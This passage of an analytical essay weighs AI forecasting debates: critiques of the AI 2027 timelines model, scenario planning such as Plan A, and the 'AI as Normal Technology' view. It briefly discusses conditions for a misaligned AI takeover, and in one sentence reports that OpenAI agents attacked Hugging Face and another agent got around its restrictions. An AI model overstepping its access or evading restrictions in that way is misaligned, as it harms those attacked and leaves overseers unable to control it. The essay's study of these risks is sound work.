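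The model used two methods. One, "time horizon extension", extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizons to estimate when it will reach the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Each forecaster decides how long that horizon is. Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years.

The authors' preferred method, "benchmarks and gaps", first estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. It then adds time for AI to master what the test leaves out, such as large and complicated programs.

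titotal found that the curve the authors had fitted to RE-Bench scores never entered the simulation. The fitted curve gave an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for matching the best humans. The simulation instead used each forecaster's own range, which was September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The authors replied that forecasters may reasonably adjust a curve by judgement and that their write-up had included the adjusted dates, though not clearly enough. They largely agreed that the RE-Bench step had no point, and they left it out of their next model.

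### A curve that reaches infinity

In the first method, the time horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double. If growth is exponential, every later doubling also takes 4.5 months. But the authors gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

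The horizon therefore doubles infinitely many times in less than four years. For any date after that, the formula gives no meaningful answer.

As titotal pointed out, the 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon. A Reddit user changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for a superhuman coder. The table shows why. Its figures leave out any speed-up from AI doing research and count 2,000 working hours in a year.

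| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Time if growth is exponential | Time if growth is superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The authors reply that it is wrong to change only the starting horizon, because a much weaker AI would also improve more slowly. For a 15-nanosecond horizon to fall on the same curve, its first doubling would have to take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 163 years.

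This answers the nanosecond test, but it doesn't justify the 10% figure, which has a large effect on the date. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 90 months. At 20%, it would take less than 23 months. The original model treated 10% as certain, and its authors say they spent little time considering other curves. Lifland later used his own coding experience to estimate how hard successive doublings would be, and found that the curve probably rises too quickly at short horizons. He kept the curve for the next model, with a median of 8%, because he had found no better one that was as simple.

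The authors argue that an AI's time horizon could become infinite. They measure a task by how long it takes a person, so an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit to its horizon. If developers can build such an AI with a finite amount of compute, the horizon's growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They also argue that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from tasks of 1,000 years to 2,000 years might take less progress than going from one minute to two.

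titotal doubts that this applies to language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short tasks. Even if the authors are right, their argument doesn't show that growth was already superexponential in 2025, when the horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland himself expects a substantial effect only once horizons reach weeks or months.

### The fit to past data

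The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. At the start of the simulation, research went 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI, rising to 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder existed. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the figure for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing research down.

The authors traced this to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the speed-up above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole multiplier. Halfway through the simulation, the results are:

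code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

Fixing the bug moved the median date back by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit METR's past measurements much better, though the exponential curve fit the oldest ones worse. The authors admit the good fit was partly luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it.

A good fit would not have proved much anyway, because METR had only 11 data points. titotal found another curve that fitted them just as well but predicted a time horizon of a few months in 2030, whereas the superexponential curve predicted an infinite one. titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit the data, with dates for a superhuman coder ranging from mid-2026 to never. The authors said they liked and agreed with this part of the critique.

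They also apologised for a graph used to publicise the scenario. Its curve was simplified, had its own bug, and came from neither method. Alexander and Kokotajlo had compared new AI results with this graph and presented them as some support for the forecast. The authors note that the curve rose faster in 2025 than their typical simulation, so the real model would have made the new results look even more favourable. That is a fair defence against the charge of exaggeration, but readers could not tell which curve they were looking at.

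### How much the corrections changed

Corrections from two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and a few from the authors themselves moved the first method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The authors say such corrections are normal in a young field. They also argue that people have to rely on some forecast. For example, a student who chooses law school is assuming that AI won't make the degree worthless too soon. In their view, a rough model combined with intuition is a better guide than intuition alone.

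This is a good reason to build and publish models, but it doesn't mean outsiders should put much weight on the result. A date that moves by 27 months when critics check the code gives little independent support for any particular year. Publishing the code helped titotal check it, but few readers will look so closely. *The practical value of flawed models* is by a reader who ran the simulation and set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but even this reader missed many of the problems titotal found.

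The story's date was also earlier than its authors' medians, which at publication were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one author explains that by the time their views had changed, it was too late to rewrite the story to happen a year later. They did note in a front-page footnote that the date was close to their single most likely year and that their medians were later.

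In their reply to titotal, the authors still called 2027 plausible, though less likely than when they published the scenario. If a superhuman coder does arrive that year, the original, faulty model's median of August 2027 will have been closer than the corrected one. That would not show that the 2025 curve was sound, because a badly chosen curve can still give the right date.

### Grading the first year

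The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions for 2025. It first found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later said "more like 75%". In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75%, after 31 months, in November 2027.

The grading is useful because the predictions could have failed badly. If progress had gone at 10% of the forecast pace, the scenario would have been indefensible. But the authors chose which predictions to count and how to average them, and predictions about benchmark scores are much easier to grade than predictions about how a government will behave. Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, thinks the AI safety community judges the scenario's political predictions very selectively. His criticisms appear in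 *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project.

Zvi calls the predictions in *AI 2027* remarkably accurate so far. He also cites Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and Greenblatt, a co-author of *AI 2040*, who came second out of 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI progress in 2025. These records are a good reason to take the forecasters seriously about the next year or two. They are much weaker evidence about superhuman AI, because the predictions for 2025 were about slightly better versions of systems that already existed. Predicting benchmark scores well doesn't show that someone can predict whether an AI will hide its aims. The record would be more convincing if an outside judge scored a list of predictions fixed in advance.

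### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is:

0.8¹⁰ = 10.7%

Detail can hide this problem by making a story easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. The forecasters gave a higher probability when the question also included a Soviet invasion of Poland, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

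The figure of 10.7% is too low if the steps tend to happen together. Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress is fast and alignment is hard, in which case each step is 95% likely, and that each is otherwise 65% likely. Every step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now:

(0.95¹⁰ + 0.65¹⁰) / 2 = 30.6%

The steps in *AI 2027* could be connected. For example, faster AI research would leave less time to test each system and give governments more reason to fear falling behind.

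A catastrophe could also happen without following the story exactly, for example without the theft of an American model. Suppose again that the steps are independent, and that whenever one fails there is an even chance of another route around it. The chance of getting past each step, directly or by another route, is then 90%, and the chance of reaching the end rises to 35%.

Any takeover by misaligned AI requires AI that can overpower people, aims that lead it to do so, and a failure to stop it in time. If these conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance, the chance of a takeover can't be higher than about 51%, however many ways it could happen. If any one of them has only a 20% chance, the chance of a takeover can't be higher than 20%. Critics of *AI 2027* therefore do better to dispute these conditions than to count the events in its story.

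The problem is worse for a plan than for a warning, since a plan usually needs particular things to go right. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Zvi quotes, first thought that Plan A needed too many unlikely things to happen, though he went on to call it a good plan for a very hard problem. Zvi replies, correctly, that surprising things happen all the time and that a scenario without any would be even less likely, but this doesn't make the particular surprises Plan A needs any more likely. Greenblatt's better answer is that the plan would still help if governments carried out only part of it or did it badly.

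### Does detail mislead or expose mistakes?

Krier thinks a detailed scenario can make weak ideas look coherent, because its writers fix certain assumptions at the start and readers then have to argue within them. He says it is fairly easy to design a story that favours a particular outcome. He compares Plan A to a highly leveraged bet because it recommends drastic policies based on a series of disputed assumptions. He would rather let society learn by trial and error, with precautions against a few dangers such as biological weapons.

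The AI Futures Project says in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that a coherent scenario is very hard to write. The group often found that an idea it liked contradicted another part of the plan, and had to choose between them. It says most AI policy papers avoid this by making no real claims about the future. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025), an essay the group wrote while working on Plan A, argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help.

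Plan A shows how detail exposes mistakes. It specifies how fast compute would grow, so Davidson could calculate that an intelligence explosion might take less than a day if the deal collapsed in 2040. He could not have done this with a paper that called only for "international cooperation on compute."

Coherence is still a weak test of truth, because many incompatible stories are coherent. Krier objects that Plan A moves too quickly from AI that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal and able to replace almost all workers. Making Plan A's economic forecast consistent with the rest of its story wouldn't answer this objection, because Krier disputes the assumptions behind the whole story. Scenarios by people who don't share those assumptions would be a better test. The AI Futures Project ran a contest to encourage such scenarios, and titotal responded with "Slopworld", though titotal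 doesn't present it as a forecast.

Stories may also leave out dangers that are hard to imagine. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that the scenario, like most science fiction, will prove easier to understand than the real future. A policy could handle every problem in such a story and still fail because of something nobody thought to include.

### Prediction and recommendation

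The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". But the story also contains many predictions, and Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, argues in "Selective Optimism" that readers can't easily separate them from the recommendations. In Zvi's summary, Ngo sees *AI 2040* as an optimistic forecast in which some parts are goals and others are included for realism.

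In Plan A, people hand power to AI in 2040 faster than Ngo would prefer and, according to Zvi, faster than the authors would prefer. This makes the scenario hard to interpret, because a reader could reasonably assume from the title that it describes what its authors want.

The authors accept much of this criticism. They told Krier they wished they had separated description from recommendation more clearly. They point readers to a separate list of assumptions, which helps people who read it, but anyone who knows only the story will probably miss the distinction. The authors still think scenarios, despite their flaws, are a better way to recommend AI policy than any alternative.

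### The date, the race and the reader

Ngo also suggested removing the dates from *AI 2040*, because readers would focus on the year and overlook the details. Zvi replied that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out. *AI 2027* supports Ngo's concern. Its front page already had a footnote about the date, but seven months after publication the authors had to add another note to prevent misunderstandings. Dating events from a milestone, for example "18 months after the first superhuman coder", could partly avoid the problem, since it would keep the pace of the story without tying it to a calendar year.

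Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, supports the aim of getting people to act but calls the scenario fiction rather than science. He thinks its storytelling convinces readers more than its forecasting does, and that stirring up fear could harm the cause of AI safety. The story gives no probabilities for most of its events, though these would have helped readers judge for themselves.

The authors point out that their front page called the scenario a "best guess" and compared it to military exercises about a war over Taiwan. They have since added a warning that the timelines forecast relies substantially on intuition. The comparison with military exercises suits a story meant to test policies, but it is a weaker defence of a forecast, because officers who play out an invasion in 2027 don't treat the exercise as evidence that one will happen that year.

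A story about a race might also encourage one. In *AI 2027*, fear of China pushes the Americans into their worst decision. This is meant as a warning, but a reader who already distrusts China could conclude that the US has to win. Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race makes both countries invest more, and their argument applies to fiction too. Ngo objected to the emphasis on competition with China in *AI 2040*. Zvi replied that he dislikes it too, but thinks people in Washington would dismiss a story that ignored the competition. That explains the emphasis but doesn't reduce the risk of encouraging a race. Vance's interest shows that *AI 2027* reached powerful people, but not which lesson they took from it.

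A reader in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum doubts that policymakers will find much of the new scenario persuasive, because it is too strange. Alexander suggests a more modest use for the scenario in *Introducing Plan A*. Even if every date in it is wrong, voters can respond to a politician who proposes banning data centres or cutting safety rules to compete with China by asking where the policy would lead and whether the result would be as good as Plan A.

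### Several futures instead of one

Giving readers several contrasting stories can also keep them from fixing on one date or outcome. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin surveys the available methods and concludes that none can reliably predict the future of AI. These methods can still widen the range of futures people consider, so that fewer events surprise them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, uses this approach in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its five scenarios differ mainly in how AI progresses and how many actors lead its development. AI research may automate itself and lead quickly to fully autonomous agents, or progress may level off and produce narrower tools. One actor may dominate development, or several may compete. Each scenario has two possible endings.

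Like *AI 2027*, the CFG scenarios have year-by-year storylines, but they are meant to show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems. Openly available models, for example, can spread power more widely but also make misuse easier, so CFG recommends building stronger defences alongside them. Policymakers can check whether a measure works in all five futures or only in one. Incident reporting would be useful whether progress was fast or slow. A strict limit on data centres would be hard to justify if AI progress had already levelled off.

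Five stories can still share the same mistakes. The CFG team consulted independent experts, but it also got informal feedback from existing scenario projects such as *AI 2027*, so its scenarios are not completely independent of theirs. The number of stories of each kind also doesn't indicate how likely that kind of future is, though readers may assume that all five are equally likely.

Policymakers therefore still need probabilities, but rough ones are often enough. Suppose a measure does ten units of good if progress is fast and one unit of harm if it is slow. It is worth adopting if the chance of fast progress is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Someone who puts that chance at 30% and someone who puts it at 80% should both support it, even if they disagree about dates.

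## What if there is no critical period?

AI could change society as much as electricity did but take decades to do it. Institutions would then have time to notice and correct problems, and no short span of years would contain most of the danger. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025.

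"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will spread through the economy roughly as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The paper doesn't claim that AI is safe or unimportant. In its view, AI will become far more advanced than it is today. Its main concerns are harms such as inequality, mass surveillance and damage to democracy, which could build up over many years.

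### Why better AI might change the world slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these methods into products, and adoption is people and companies deciding to use them. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture he gave in July, Narayanan adds a slower stage, in which whole industries reorganise around the technology. He thinks this takes decades and has barely begun, even in software engineering.

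His main example is the electric factory. Owners first swapped their steam engines for electric power and gained little. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to rearrange their factories around the assembly line and change how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. The program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by learning from its mistakes in games against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes could kill people.

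This argument would hold even if AI research became extremely fast, unlike the argument that a shortage of compute will slow that research, because companies would still have to retrain their staff and governments would still have to change the law.

### How much could superintelligence do?

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people overestimate what intelligence can achieve by itself. Humans became powerful mainly by accumulating knowledge and tools, and AI is another tool. A superintelligence would therefore have to outperform people who use AI, not people without it.

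Some limits would apply to any mind. Narayanan points out that chaos makes it impossible to forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, and he thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this. New medicines need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and people like him who don't.

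But an AI would not need to be omnipotent to take over. It could be unable to predict next year's weather and still be much better than people at hacking and planning. The limits may also slow defence more than attack, as clinical trials delay vaccines but not viruses. People who use AI keep their advantage only while they add something to what the AI can do alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a human partner can now do little better than accept the machine's moves, but they expect few important tasks to become like chess.

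Narayanan and Kapoor made this claim testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander disagreed in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that there is no reason evolution would have made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they were comparing AI with trained teams using modern tools, whose abilities do not depend mainly on biology.

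The prediction about persuasion has since been partly tested. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This makes it harder to believe that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion, but it doesn't refute the exact prediction, because many people give to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made that objection to an earlier test that used donations.

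### Resilience or restriction?

Non-proliferation means limiting who can get powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm.

They give several reasons. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions would have to become harsher every year to work. If only a few companies may build powerful models, most products will depend on those models and share their weaknesses, just as the many machines running Windows in the 2000s were vulnerable to the same computer worms. Restrictions can also take useful tools away from defenders. A model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because the same persuasive email could be an advertisement or part of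 a fraud. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) adds an example from computer security. Programs called fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed human testers for years. Anyone could download them, including criminals, yet they became a standard tool of defence. The paper also argues that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. Advanced chips come closer to one than the paper allows, though a dangerous project will need fewer of them each year.

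Séb Krier also prefers adaptation to a grand plan. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him arguing that governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, whereas Plan A fixes too much in advance. He thinks the worst abuses of the past came more often from states than from companies. Plan A's inspections would catch a country that broke the deal, but he sees little in them that would stop a government from misusing its new powers.

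The AI Futures Project replies that an American president can already commandeer companies under emergency law, and that publishing AI research would let the public see what the government can see. It also says Plan A would allow ten years of trial and error, whereas a race might allow only a few months. The point about time is a good one, because trial and error works only if people survive their errors and have time to learn from them. The reply on state power is weaker, since a government with some emergency powers could still do more harm if it also had a permanent inspection system.

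### What the evidence of 2026 supports

AI's abilities have grown very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

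Narayanan and his colleagues tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. They found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so someone would have to check all its work.

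Narayanan has stated few conditions under which he would change his mind. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. In his July lecture, he still thought that no agent could yet be general-purpose, fully automated and suitable for high-stakes work all at once.

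The economic evidence also fits slow adoption. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

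Narayanan's account of software engineering can explain the difference. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and maintaining it. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, engineers could finish at most 1.5 times as much work:

1 / (1 − 1/3) = 1.5

An ordinary economy in 2026 does not settle the argument, however, because *AI 2027* also expects AI to spread gradually until it can do almost everything people can. *AI is not normal technology* likewise argues that the effects may be gradual at first even if the technology is not normal. Evidence about AI research distinguishes the two views better, but it is mixed. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. But in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues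 gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Slow adoption is also weak evidence about safety. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the economic half of Narayanan and Kapoor's view but, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), questions their confidence about risk. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to adopt AI. An AI company doesn't have to wait either, because it can use a new model in its own research immediately.

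Narayanan and Kapoor argued that organisations give AI important work only after it has behaved well in less important work. They expected a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense to fail early, and its developers to shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did pause its work and repair its systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the agents had enough access to carry out the attack before they had shown that they would obey the rules, and another agent got around its restrictions in September.

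### Which mistake would be worse?

If governments took emergency measures and no critical period came, they would have restricted research for nothing and delayed useful products, including tools for defence. Some of their new powers might last. After a wave of terrorism with dynamite, Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance. Other restrictions have been reversed. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The people who raised a false alarm would also lose some credibility, so the public might ignore a later warning that was better founded.

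If governments did nothing unusual and a critical period did come, they would have no inspectors, no agreement with rivals and perhaps no legal power to stop a dangerous project, and they might have only months to get them. Nobody could recall the powerful models that people had already downloaded. Stronger defences would still help against moderate attacks, but people might permanently lose control of AI.

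Whether governments should act depends on how likely the danger is, even though extinction is worse than an unnecessary law. If the severity of a catastrophe were enough to justify action, it would justify any measure against any imaginable catastrophe. Emergency powers could also lead to a permanent dictatorship, which is an existential catastrophe too.

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose emergency measures lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by b percentage points if a critical period comes, and do nothing useful if it doesn't. In both cases they raise the risk of permanent dictatorship by a points. Even if lost benefits count for nothing, the measures lower the total risk only if the chance of a critical period is above a / b:

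| Risk removed if a critical period comes | Measures add 0.1 points of risk | Measures add 1 point | Measures add 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Above 1% | Above 10% | Above 50% |
| 2 points | Above 5% | Above 50% | Never worth it |

Someone who thinks a critical period is 5% likely and someone who thinks it is 60% likely should both support the measures in the 1% case. In the 10% case, only the second person should support them, however strongly both feel about extinction.

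Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but nobody has comparable records or a precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are weak, but governments still have to judge where AI is heading, even if they leave the numbers out. FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) notes that officials' views on this often shape their priorities implicitly. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also depends on such a judgement. They recommend cautiously encouraging competition and openly available models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. This makes sense only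 if a dangerous superintelligence is unlikely enough, or if governments could change course in time.

They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until further measurements ruled that out. This is a good reason to fund research, but not to treat the risk as zero in the meantime. The asteroid would also have given people seven years' warning, whereas decisive evidence that an AI is misaligned might arrive only after the AI has become too powerful to stop.

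### What the two sides agree on

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

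They disagreed about whether that will happen. Kapoor and Narayanan think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself. The *AI 2027* team then gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

All five thought that AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The last two predictions now look too conservative. Lifland and his colleagues now think that top-expert-dominating AI may well arrive before 2028, and AI systems have already produced hundreds of mathematical results.

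Their agreement on policy has lasted better, because it depends less on dates. They wrote that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI independent control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They wanted companies to publish their safety measures and let in independent auditors, and governments to protect whistleblowers and hire people who understand the technology. Both sides also thought a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, so the public should learn quickly about new abilities and safety incidents.

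These policies make sense in both pictures of the future, as do better outbreak detection, checks on orders for synthetic DNA and help for hospitals to secure their computers. Testing models before release may too, since Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary tests a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. Long bans on research or new models make sense in at most one of the two pictures, as does the unrestricted release of every powerful model.

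Agreement has produced little action. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan could find no concrete federal measures even on transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers. They blame this partly on the fact that resilience requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. They warn that governments that keep neglecting resilience may eventually have to take emergency measures that cost more and protect people less.
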